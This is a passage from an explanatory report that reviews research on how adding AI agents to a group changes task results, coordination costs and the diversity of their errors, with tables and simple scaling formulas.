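Shiller's billions in 2050 and IDC's 2.2 billion in 2030 are compatible, because most business agents would score low on his five traits. He disagrees more directly with Epoch AI about what will limit the numbers. He thinks a shortage of computing power is unlikely to be the main constraint, because the chip industry has kept up with demand for half a century. Epoch AI's evidence of a shortage covers only the last few years, when demand grew much faster than factories could expand. Such a shortage could limit the number of agents in 2028 but make little difference to the number in 2050.

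## What happens to results when agents are added

Suppose one agent needs six hours to write a flood report for a council, and the council wants to know whether eight agents would write a better one. If the eight also get six hours, they can write up to eight times as many tokens as the single agent. To give both sides the same number of tokens, the council would have to let the single agent work for 48 hours or stop the eight after 45 minutes. The eight agents could easily produce the better report when the time is equal but the worse one when the tokens are.

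A comparison at equal time shows how good a result a group can reach by a deadline. A comparison at equal tokens written shows whether dividing the work helps, or whether one agent would have gained as much from working longer. A comparison at equal cost also has to count the tokens read, because AI companies charge for those too and agents in a group have to read each other's messages. In an invented example, a single agent and a group each write 8 million tokens at $10 per million. The single agent reads 20 million tokens and the group 60 million, at $1 per million, so the single agent costs $100 and the group $140.

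The choice of test matters for projections too. A company with enough chips for 1,000 agents can put them all on one problem or give each agent its own. An equal-time test may show that 1,000 agents do better on the problem than one, but it leaves out what the other 999 could have done on other problems.

### From one agent to 1,024

Zhan and colleagues compared groups of agents given the same amount of time on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents rebuild a program from scratch. The agents can run the original program, but they can't read its code or use the internet. After six hours, hidden tests measure how often the copy behaves like the original. The researchers chose the five tasks on which leading models had scored worst. The programs in these tasks process video (FFmpeg), simulate molecules (gromacs), convert documents (pandoc), run the programming language PHP, and index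 code (ctags).

Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents posted short notes on a shared board, including notes about ideas that had failed, so that others wouldn't waste time on them. A single agent rarely keeps going for six hours, so the software prompted it to find more work whenever it tried to stop.

| Task and group sizes | Pass rate | Doublings | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
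| Five tasks, 1 to 8 agents | 19.31% to 20.68% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Five tasks, 8 to 32 agents | 20.68% to 26.52% | 2 | 2.9 |
| Five tasks, 32 to 128 agents | 26.52% to 28.78% | 2 | 1.1 |
| pandoc, 1 to 128 agents | 33.89% to 50.94% | 7 | 2.4 |
| pandoc, 128 to 1,024 agents | 50.94% to 55.06% | 3 | 1.4 |

On pandoc, adding agents beyond 128 still improved results, but by progressively less. The average over the five tasks rose less evenly, with very little gain from the first three doublings and most of the gain from the next two. Zhan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of this unevenness may be due to chance.

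Only pandoc has a result for 1,024 agents, and it isn't a typical task. If the same pandoc runs are part of the five-task average, the other four programs gained about 7.6 points on average from 128 agents, compared with 17 for pandoc. Pandoc is also the smallest of the five programs, with about 104,000 lines of code against 2.8 million for PHP. That is only about 100 lines of the original program for each of the 1,024 agents. A larger program might give them more separate work, but the results for the other four tasks suggest it might also be harder for agents to rebuild together.

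To reduce clashes, the researchers launched one agent every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 started about an hour and three-quarters into the run. The time available to each agent adds up to about 4,840 agent-hours for the largest group, 700 for the group of 128 and six for the single agent. The gain on pandoc per doubling of agent-hours still falls from about 2.5 points to 1.5, so the late starts explain little of the slowdown.

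Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, the group of 128 was passing more than 30 per cent of the tests after half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The single agent was still below 30 per cent after two hours. To reach 30 per cent, the group used up to 15 agent-hours and the single agent between two and six. The group was at least four times as fast, but probably needed more computing.

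Zhan and colleagues also read the agents' records to see how they organised themselves. In groups of eight, agents agreed on how their parts of the program would fit together, and one switched to other work after finding that another agent was already doing the same thing. In a group of 32, several agents approved a change to the PHP copy. When another agent found a case where the change failed, they withdrew their approval until its author had fixed the problem.

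At 128 agents, workers began to choose reviewers by past experience and return to the same ones. Two agents working on pandoc agreed that a change's author would test it and a colleague would check and merge it, and others copied this routine. After some failures, they changed it so that the colleague did all the updating, testing and merging. At 1,024 agents, several workers specialised in merging. An agent with finished code could ask a few of them at once, give the job to the first to answer, and cancel the other requests.

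These episodes don't show how much the division of labour contributed to the scores, because the researchers did not compare groups that specialised with groups that couldn't. Some of the specialised work, such as merging, was needed only because so many agents were changing the same program.

The experiment can't separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computing either. Zhan and colleagues give no token totals, but 128 agents must have used far more tokens than one. An equal-token comparison would be slow, because a single agent would need about 29 days to match their 700 agent-hours. The paper doesn't report a more practical test, in which 128 agents would work separately and submit the best of their 128 copies.

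### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues studied much smaller groups, of up to four agents, on a wider range of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of working. One was a single agent, and the other four were group designs:

- *Independent* agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers together without checking them.
- *Centralised* agents report to an orchestrator, which checks and combines their work.
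- *Decentralised* agents discuss the task with all the others over several rounds.
- *Hybrid* groups have an orchestrator, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

| Task | One agent | A stronger group design | A weaker group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% (independent) |
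| Everyday business software | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% (independent) |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Adding agents improved results in financial analysis because its parts can be done in parallel. In one example, the first agent read news about a merger, the second read company filings, and the third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all of this in sequence and covered less.

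In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Because the recipe is quick to look up and every agent can see the inventory, two of the three agents had nothing useful to do, and the group used much of its budget on messages.

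Across all tasks and group designs, groups scored on average 0.3 per cent lower than single agents, with a standard deviation of 37.5 per cent. Knowing only that a developer has added a few agents is therefore no good reason to expect either a gain or a loss.

Kim and colleagues found that groups tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45 per cent, adding agents usually made the result worse. But decentralised groups did better on the business tasks than a single agent, even though the single agent already completed 62.9 per cent of them. The researchers combined such patterns in a statistical model, which picked the best way of working in 87 per cent of cases that were not used to fit it. The model was much worse at predicting scores, explaining only a little over a third of their variation. The number of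 agents had no clear effect of its own, but no group had more than four agents, so there was little variation in size from which to estimate an effect.

The study also estimated how much extra work arises when agents pass on each other's mistakes or fail to coordinate. Taking a single agent as 1, the figure was 4.4 for centralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. Groups with an orchestrator apparently catch more errors before they reach the final answer. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, so the 17.2 does not mean that independent groups failed 17 times as often. The extra-work estimates also did not improve the statistical model's predictions of scores once it included the other measurements.

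It isn't entirely clear what Kim and colleagues held equal when they compared groups with single agents. They write in one place that they matched the total number of steps and in another that they matched tokens, but they also report that groups used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. If groups did use more tokens, the extra computing may explain part of the gain in finance, while the losses in planning happened in spite of it. The results for terminal work and software faults are less precise than the rest because they come from only 20 tasks for each combination.

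### Peaks at four or five agents

Two studies from 2026 found that results improved up to a certain group size and then got worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested one to eight agents, which discussed exam questions over three rounds. They spoke in turn, each reading everything said so far, and the agent that started the discussion gave the final answer. All ran on the same model but had different personalities, such as "skeptical" or "friendly".

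With two large models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell as agents were added. With smaller versions of both, it fell as the group grew. Every agent reads the whole discussion, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of agents, and larger groups use much more computing.

Accuracy may fall in larger groups because models lose track of long discussions. To test this, Li and colleagues added meaningless text so that groups of every size read the same amount. Qwen's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.78 per cent with two agents to 72.55 per cent with four, then fell to 64.71 per cent with eight, so the length of the text alone can't explain the peak. A similar pattern appeared in AutoGen, a software framework in which any agent can speak next. Llama's algebra score fell from 75 per cent with four or five agents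 to 50 per cent with six.

The exact position of the peak is much less certain, because Li and colleagues used only 17 questions per subject and asked each three times. In the filler test, the percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers. They also limit their rule to systems in which at least two group sizes do as well as a single agent. This excludes systems in which groups never help, which makes a rise before the fall more likely.

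Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested one, three, five and seven agents on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The agents worked one after another. The group of three had a solver, a tester and a summariser, and the larger groups added jobs such as exploring the system beforehand and approving the final result.

| Agents, all running GPT-5-mini | Tasks solved | Tokens written, relative to one agent |
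|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 2 |
| 5 | 34.8% | 2.4 |
| 7 | 31.5% | 4.2 |

The success rate fell at seven agents largely because the group ran out of time. It exceeded the time limit on about 50 of the 89 tasks in an average run, compared with about three for the single agent. Extra agents made little difference when the model was too weak for most of the tasks. With GPT-5-nano, the success rate stayed near 10 per cent at every group size.

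The peak is slight, because three agents and five differ by less than one task per run. Results also varied a lot from run to run. The single agent solved about 26 tasks in an average run, but 38 different tasks across three runs. Three attempts by one agent could therefore cover more tasks than one attempt by a group of three, given a reliable way to recognise the correct solutions.

In both studies the agents took turns, so adding agents made each job take longer. Agents that work at the same time don't have this disadvantage, and their best group size may be very different.

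### One agent with as many tokens as nine

Zarov and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a group does better than one agent with the same number of tokens. In *Avalon-M1*, the chief agent could hire up to two, four or eight specialists. The researchers made a single agent write at least as many tokens as the largest group. If it submitted an answer too early, the software rejected the answer and prompted the agent to keep improving its work. The last column shows their results from making eight separate attempts and then selecting among them.

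| Test | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports | 50.5% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Web search | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
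| Work in a computer terminal | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Difficult software repairs | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

On 11 tests, the group with eight hires beat the ordinary single agent, and the agent with equal tokens achieved about four fifths of that gain. This estimate favours the group because it leaves out the tests on which the group did worse. Over all 14 tests with an equal-token run, the average gain over the ordinary single agent was 4.1 points for the group, 3.7 for the agent with equal tokens and 3.3 for the eight separate attempts. Most of the benefit on these tests therefore came from using more tokens, and a single agent could use them almost as well.

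The averages combine tasks with very different results. Professional work gained 15.6 points from the group but only 3.8 from separate attempts, probably because the work has to be divided up and its parts put back together. In web search, separate attempts did better than the group. An agent that finds the right page can usually show that it is right, so often only one of the eight needs to find it.

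Kim and colleagues found that independent agents did much worse than a single agent at web research. The aggregator in that study joined the agents' answers without choosing between them, whereas Zarov and colleagues had a model pick the best one. The two studies also used different tests and models, but the contrast is a further sign of how much the selection step matters.

The group's clearest advantage was speed. The single agent given the same number of tokens took about three times as long on average, for example 132 minutes per mathematical proof instead of 48. These times are estimates that assume every agent writes 50 tokens a second, so they exclude delays caused by busy hardware. A customer with a deadline might well pay for a group that gives the same answer in a third of the time. But finishing sooner with the same number of tokens adds little to how much a fixed stock of chips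 can achieve.

A group also needs time to get organised. When agents had only three minutes to research a report, the group did worse than the single agent, but with five minutes or more it did better. In another experiment, agents worked on open-ended research and engineering problems for up to 12 hours. Groups with up to two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and finished with scores of 0.192 and 0.198, compared with its 0.185. The group with up to eight hires finished below the single agent, at 0.181.

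Zarov and colleagues had trained their model to work in such organisations. When they put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same organisation, each did worse in 12 of 16 tests than it did alone. The researchers think these models may have struggled with the unfamiliar software rather than with cooperation in general. Either way, a group's gain depends on the model and its training as well as on the task. As models learn to work in groups, measurements on today's models may underestimate what later groups of the same size can do.

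During training, doubling the number of specialists increased the lines of code a group wrote by about 24 per cent when the task had a fixed specification, and by about 58 per cent when it allowed many different approaches. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and the calculation understates the growth because it leaves out the chief agent. Still, the difference suggests that large groups are more useful when there is more than one good way to proceed.

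### Teams of a hundred agents and earlier claims

Anthropic has tested teams of one to 100 agents on tasks lasting 24 hours. According to Zarov and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own report on the model, shows that scores rose with team size, but by less and less. When translating mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, 100 agents with only messaging tools organised themselves into two tiers, with about a dozen acting as deputies between the lead agent and the rest. On a task that involved building a knowledge base, a team running the same model formed no such hierarchy.

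This fits the results on pandoc, where larger groups also kept gaining, but more slowly. It is weaker evidence on whether the agents used their computing well, because 100 agents can use many more tokens in 24 hours than one can.

Earlier research was often more optimistic. Kim and colleagues set out to test a slogan taken from the title of a 2024 paper, *More Agents Is All You Need*. They argue that the optimism came partly from the choice of tasks. On short programming exercises that an agent can answer in one go, results kept improving as groups grew to five agents, because a vote among them can correct individual mistakes. In longer tasks, an early mistake can change everything that follows, and a vote at the end may come too late to correct it.

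MacNet, another 2024 project, connected more than a thousand agents. Li and colleagues say its messages travel along a network without loops, and each agent receives only the information passed to it locally. Quality followed a logistic curve as the network grew. Each of Li and colleagues' own agents read the whole discussion, which may be one reason their results peaked with so few agents. Kim and colleagues cite later work that found no universal pattern of this kind, so MacNet's curve can't be assumed to hold for other groups of agents.

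### Which tasks gained and which lost

| Task | Effect of adding agents | Largest group tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding pandoc | Gained at every step reported, more slowly beyond 128 agents | 1,024 (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Rebuilding five large programs | Gained, mostly between 8 and 128 agents | 128 (Zhan and colleagues) |
| Financial analysis | Large gain in one study, small gain in the other | 4 (Kim and colleagues), 9 (Zarov and colleagues) |
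| Professional work and research reports | Gained up to the largest group | 9 (Zarov and colleagues) |
| Mathematical proofs | Gained, with the best result at up to 4 hires | 9 (Zarov and colleagues) |
| Abstract algebra questions | Gained up to 4 or 5 agents, then lost | 8 (Li and colleagues) |
| Work in a computer terminal | Mixed, with losses in the largest groups | 7 (Sander and colleagues), 9 (Zarov and colleagues) |
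| Fixing faults in software | Lost in one study, gained with up to 2 hires and lost with up to 8 in the other | 4 (Kim and colleagues), 9 (Zarov and colleagues) |
| Planning in Minecraft | Lost with every group design | 4 (Kim and colleagues) |

Adding agents improved results on some programming tasks and worsened them on others. Agents rebuilding a whole program can work on its many features separately, while a single fault may be in one place that only one agent can usefully change. Zarov and colleagues mention an experiment in which 16 agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Extra agents stopped helping when all the agents ran into the same fault.

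The effect can also be hard to detect in small groups. On ProgramBench, the Avalon organisation with up to eight hires scored 31.2 per cent, barely more than the single agent's 30.6. On their five tasks, Zhan and colleagues found a gain of only 1.4 points from one agent to eight, but a further 8.1 points from eight to 128. An experiment that stopped at eight would have missed most of the improvement. Larger groups might also improve results on some of the tasks where adding agents lowered scores, since these studies tested none of those tasks with more than nine agents. This is unlikely for Minecraft planning, where each step has to wait for the one before.

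## Why each added agent contributes less

In most experiments where groups did better than a single agent, the gain per added agent shrank as the group grew, and in some the results eventually got worse. One main reason is that agents tend to make the same mistakes, so a new one often adds little that the others lack. The other is that agents have to coordinate, which tends to take more work as the group grows.

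Coordination overhead and shared errors can occur separately. If a thousand copies of one model vote without communicating, they need almost no coordination but may all be wrong about the same things. A thousand agents with very different knowledge may share few mistakes and still get little done, because they spend their time in discussion.

### Effective team size

Suppose the council asks ten agents whether its flood wall is high enough. Each answers yes or no and has the same probability *p* of being right. The correlation *r* describes how far their mistakes coincide. If *r* is 0, a mistake by one agent makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. If *r* is 1, the agents are always right or wrong together.

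To see how much this matters, score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent scores has that variance divided by *n*, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If every pair of agents has correlation *r*, they cancel less well, and the variance of the average is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The effective team size is the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much:

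*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Survey researchers use the same correction, since people from one village often give similar answers. If the correlation *r* is 0.1, then 10 agents count as about 5.3 independent ones, 100 as about 9.2 and 1,000 as about 9.9. The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 in this case.

Majority voting also depends on agents being independent. If 1,000 independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, about 600 will be right on any question, and the majority will almost never be wrong. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, the majority is right only about 74 per cent of the time, if we treat the group as 9.9 independent voters.

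That figure also depends on how the mistakes coincide. If the agents all gave one shared answer to a tenth of the questions and answered the rest independently, the correlation would again be 0.1, but the majority would be right 96 per cent of the time. Effective team size is therefore only a rough guide to the accuracy of a vote.

### The Ringelmann law

The formula above assumes that the correlation is the same in a large team as in a small one. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let it change with the number of agents:

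*r* = *c* × *n*<sup>−β</sup>.

The law is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose measurements, published in 1913, showed that each person pulling a rope contributes less as the group grows.

The number *c* sets the level of the correlation, and β sets how fast it falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation stays at *c*, and the effective team size cannot exceed 1/*c*. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size has no limit, but it grows more slowly than the actual size. For example, at β = 0.25, a large team needs 16 times as many agents to double its effective size. Only if β is 1 or more does the effective size grow roughly in proportion to the actual size.

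In the experiments, teams of up to 30 agents answered multiple-choice questions or mathematical word problems and then revised their answers twice. Most teams ran on a single small model, such as Qwen2.5-7B. In a debate, each agent read all the others' answers before revising. In one comparison condition, agents saw only their own previous answer, and in the other they saw answers to unrelated questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated the effective team size from how varied the final answers were. This size is 1 if all the agents agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers.

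A small pilot is enough to estimate *c* and β. The researchers run teams of two, three and five agents on a few hundred questions, calculate each team's effective size, and find the values of *c* and β that fit best. In an invented example, the correlation is 0.5 at all three sizes, so β is 0 and no team can have an effective size above 2. If the correlation instead falls from 0.5 with two agents to 0.4 with five, β is about 0.24. These cases are hard to tell apart with five agents, because the effective sizes are 1.67 and 1.92, but with 1,000 agents the law gives effective sizes of 2 and 9.

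Bertalanič and Fortuna tested such predictions on teams of 7 to 30. The table gives the average error in the predicted effective size.

| Teams | Ringelmann law | Constant correlation | Power law | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 8.3% | 32.2% | 73.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 5.8% | 6.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.9% | 14.1% | 40.8% | 69.7% |
| Mixed models | 27.4% | 27.4% | 38.5% | 80.6% |

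Comparison with the curves in the last two columns makes the law look better than it is. Those curves have three adjustable numbers, as many as there are team sizes in the pilot, so they can fit the pilot closely and still be badly wrong about larger teams. A constant correlation, which has only one adjustable number, did nearly as well as the law. The tests also stop at 30 agents, and the researchers recommend a new pilot for anything larger. Projecting to a thousand agents would require assuming that β stays the same far beyond the measured range.

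In 36 of the 44 combinations of model, task and condition, the fitted number of effective agents had a ceiling, always below three. The other eight combinations were all mathematics problems without debate. A low ceiling is less of a problem than it may seem, because the measure counts different answers, whether or not they are correct. Thirty agents that all give the right answer count as one effective agent, and a question with four options can't produce more than four effective agents, however many take part.

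More variety did not make the teams more accurate either. On the mathematics problems, 30 debating agents had an effective size of 1.8, and 30 agents that saw only their own earlier answers had 6.1. The debating team was right 26.4 per cent of the time and the other team 28.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the extra variety consisted of different wrong answers. A single agent's first attempt was right only 10 per cent of the time, so most of the gain came from revising and very little from reading what others had written.

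Debate also made shared mistakes harder to correct, because it left the group with fewer independent opinions. On 48 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions, all 30 debating agents gave the same wrong answer, which no method of counting votes can repair. When agents read unrelated text instead, this happened on 11 per cent. Debate still helped individual agents, who more often switched when the majority was right. In mathematics debates among ten agents, wrong agents facing a correct majority switched to its answer 79 per cent of the time, while correct agents facing a wrong majority switched 24 per cent of the time.

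### Counting different lines of reasoning

Two agents can reach the same answer for different reasons, and a measure based only on final answers would miss this. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the agents' full written reasoning to estimate the number of effective channels, meaning sources of information that don't merely repeat one another.

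Software first turns each agent's text into a vector, a long list of numbers, as on Drexler's map of tasks. Texts with similar content have vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers tabulate the similarity of every pair and calculate the table's eigenvalues, which show how much of the group's output lies along each independent direction. They then scale the eigenvalues to add up to 1 and calculate 2<sup>*H*</sup>, where *H* is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

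For two agents whose texts have similarity *s*, the scaled eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Identical texts have a similarity of 1 and count as one channel, while unrelated texts have a similarity of 0 and count as two. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, which is equivalent to about 1.4 channels.

Yang and colleagues tested groups of 2 to 16 agents that ran on three small models and either voted or debated. These are their voting results for ARC, a set of school science questions.

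| Agents | Effective channels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different personas and models | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Giving agents personas such as "careful logician" increased the number of channels more than using different models did, but barely improved accuracy. This suggests that the number of channels partly reflects differences in wording that carry no new information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure usefulness. They also found that groups do best when the agents with correct answers reason in more varied ways than the agents with wrong answers.

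Across all tests, two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7 per cent in votes, against 65.3 per cent for 16 identical agents. The score for identical agents is an average over all three models, so some of the mixed pair's advantage may come from replacing a weak model with a stronger one. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members and mixed groups at about eight.

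The theory also explains why gains shrink even when agents don't share mistakes. Suppose each new channel supplies 30 per cent of the evidence still missing. After one channel, 70 per cent is missing, after five about 17 per cent, and after ten about 3 per cent, so an eleventh agent can add very little even if it is as good as the first.

### Mixed models and independent checks

Mixing models raises the ceiling on effective team size but doesn't remove it. In the results of *The Ringelmann Effect*, β stays at 0 for mixed teams, although the paper's abstract describes them as escaping the hard ceiling. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral in equal numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 1.7 to 2.9 effective agents on mathematics and from 1.2 to 1.9 on difficult multiple-choice questions. With 30 agents, the mixed teams' measured effective sizes were 2.3 and 1.3.

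The ceiling remains because different models also make some of the same mistakes. In an invented example, the errors of two agents have a correlation of 0.3 if the agents use the same model and 0.1 if they use different models. With one model, the ceiling is 3.3 effective agents. With agents split equally among three models it is 6, with ten models 8.3, and with 200 models 9.9. Adding more models can't raise it above 10. The first few models therefore provide most of the benefit, and to exceed 10 effective agents, developers would need models that differ more from each other.

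If a reliable test can recognise the right answer, as in many web searches, an extra agent is useful as long as it might find something the others missed. Neither Bertalanič and Fortuna nor Yang and colleagues tested this. All the agents can still overlook the same solution, and the test has to be independent of their shared mistakes. Running a program to see whether it works meets that condition better than asking another copy of the model whether the code looks right.

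Even copies of one model can catch each other's errors if they go back to the evidence. During training, the share of Zarov and colleagues' organisations with at least one peer review rose from 40 to 67 per cent. One reviewer noticed that a financial table gave earnings of 15.5 pence per share where the company had reported 10.5. But another wrongly corrected a colleague's description of a molecule after miscounting the atoms in a ring, and the colleague had to point out the error. These examples don't show how often same-model review works.

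### Why adding agents can slow a group down

The number of possible pairs in a group of *n* agents is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 45 for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Suppose every agent spends one minute a day on each of the others. That takes nine minutes of each agent's day in the group of 10 and more than 16 hours in the group of 1,000.

Some work is also impossible to divide, even if communication costs nothing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how this limits the gain from adding processors, and the same reasoning applies to agents. If a share *s* of a job has to stay with one agent and *n* agents divide the rest equally, the job gets done faster by a factor of

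1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Suppose a flood report takes one agent 100 hours, and five of those hours go on final recommendations that only one agent can write. If the other 95 hours are split evenly, ten agents finish in 14.5 hours, about seven times as fast, and a hundred finish in just under six hours. The total can never fall below five hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 20 times.

Amdahl's formula can be written as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*), which is the formula for effective team size with *s* in place of *r*, so indivisible work and shared mistakes produce curves of the same shape. A levelling curve alone can't show which is responsible, so experiments have to measure them separately.

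In both formulas, an extra agent never does harm. The computer scientist Neil Gunther's universal scalability law adds a cost that grows with the number of pairs:

*n* / (1 + *s*(*n* − 1) + *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)).

The number *k* represents the work needed to keep two agents consistent with each other, for example when they have to reconcile changes to the same text. If *k* is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's, but with any value above 0 the speed-up peaks and then falls as agents are added. The last column below uses a *k* of 0.0001.

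| Agents | Possible pairs | Speed-up with 5% indivisible work | Speed-up with a cost for each pair as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19.6 | 6.6 |

At 10 agents the extra overhead is too small to notice. Speed peaks at about 97 agents, and a group of 1,000 is slightly slower than a group of 10. An experiment that stopped at 10 agents would show almost no sign of this slowdown. Similar overhead may also explain the peak at four or five agents that Li and colleagues found.

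Both laws describe a single job of fixed size. A larger report may have more parts to divide among agents, while its final recommendations take no longer to write. How much this helps research depends on how much of the research can be done in parallel.

### Hierarchy and coordination in *Avalon-M1*

A hierarchy can keep the number of links from growing as fast as the number of pairs. If every agent except the chief reports to one superior, *n* agents have *n* − 1 links. Each link takes up the time of two agents, so the average agent has slightly fewer than two links, however large the organisation.

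Zarov and colleagues measured how much time their organisations spent on coordination across 12,852 runs of long programming and betting tasks. They counted every action aimed at another agent or at shared records, including messages, hiring and reading the archive, but not time spent waiting for messages.

Coordination took 12 per cent of working time when the chief could hire one specialist, 27 per cent with four and 30 per cent with eight. The growth slows as it would in a hierarchy. In the fitted hierarchy model, each link takes about 16 per cent of an agent's time, so the average share would level off at about 32 per cent as the organisation grew. A model in which every agent is linked to every other fits the measurements worse than their plain average does. Its best fit is 4.8 per cent per link, at which coordination would use up all working time with 22 agents.

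The hierarchy model describes the average better than the details. If eight specialists reported directly to the chief, the chief would need 130 per cent of its time to deal with them. But specialists spent only between 1 and 3 per cent of their time on the chief and, in the larger teams, about 12 per cent on each other by the end of training. The result also depends on counting the archive as coordination. Without it, the hierarchy model fits less well and the fully connected one fits better. The data cover no more than nine agents, so they can't show how coordination would grow in a group of a thousand.

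Coordination takes time, but it also prevents duplicated work and catches errors. Organisations with up to four specialists did best when they spent 5 to 15 per cent of their time on it, and larger ones did best at 15 to 20 per cent. Those that spent almost nothing or more than 40 per cent did worse than average. This may partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since a harder problem can require more discussion and also lead to a lower score.

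A larger hierarchy needs more levels. If every supervisor has eight subordinates, 1,000 agents need four levels below the chief, and a million need seven. A message between two workers at the bottom may have to pass through eight links in the smaller organisation and 14 in the larger. Zarov and colleagues' cost model includes such delays. If hand-offs added five hours of waiting to the 100-hour flood report, the maximum speed-up would fall from 20 to 10. Hierarchy can remove the need to link every pair of agents, but it adds delay and does not reduce the work that cannot be divided.

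Sparse links also save time. If each of 1,000 agents has eight partners, there are only 4,000 links, and each agent's communication load stays the same as the group grows. But opinions can still spread through the whole group. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that convergence depends mainly on the number of partners multiplied by the number of rounds, so reading one colleague's answers four times has about the same effect as reading four colleagues' answers once.

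The tests supported this best when agents already largely agreed or had several rounds of discussion. For teams of 30 on mathematics problems, agreement was 0.46 to 0.53 when the product was 2, and 0.59 to 0.63 when it was 12. Sparse links thus prevent most of the growth in messages, but they only delay the loss of independent opinions if discussion continues.

### Comparison with cities

In some respects, people become more productive as cities grow. Researchers describe this with an exponent that relates a quantity to population. At an exponent of 1, doubling the population doubles the quantity. Above 1 it more than doubles, and below 1 it less than doubles. Zarov and colleagues calculated exponents for the number of specialists in their organisations and compared them with published figures for cities and human teams.

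| Quantity | Exponent | Growth when the group doubles in size |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, agents | 0.41 | 1.3 times |
| Pairs exchanging direct messages, agents | 1.02 | 2.0 times |
| Text in shared channels, agents | 1.55 | 2.9 times |
| Mentions of colleagues by name, agents | 2.50 | 5.7 times |
| Force on a rope, people | 0.65 | 1.6 times |
| Road surface, German cities | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
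| Total wages, US cities | 1.12 | 2.2 times |
| New patents, US cities | 1.27 | 2.4 times |

In the agents' organisations, public communication grew faster than the number of specialists, while the amount of code grew more slowly. The number of pairs exchanging private messages grew about as fast as the number of specialists, so private communication stayed sparse. This pattern of growth looks much less favourable than that of wages and patents in cities, but lines of code are a poor measure of output, especially when the task asks for a fixed product.

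Leaving the chief out of the count also lowers the exponents. If output were proportional to the size of the whole organisation, including the chief, counting only the specialists would still give an exponent of about 0.73, not far above the 0.66 for open-ended tasks. The organisations had only one to eight specialists, while studies of cities compare populations that differ by several orders of magnitude. The comparison is therefore not a good reason to expect either city-like gains or a continued slowdown among thousands of agents.

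Evidence on human teams is also mixed. Zarov and colleagues cite one study in which the activity of open-source software projects grew faster than the number of developers, and a larger one in which output per developer fell.

### Small steps with a check on each

If an agent gets each step of a long job right 99 per cent of the time, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. Splitting the job into very small steps makes it possible to check each one before starting the next.

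Suppose five agents vote on every step, each is wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, so the group has a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. With nine agents, it has about the same chance of completing a million steps correctly. A job a thousand times as long therefore needs fewer than twice as many votes per step.

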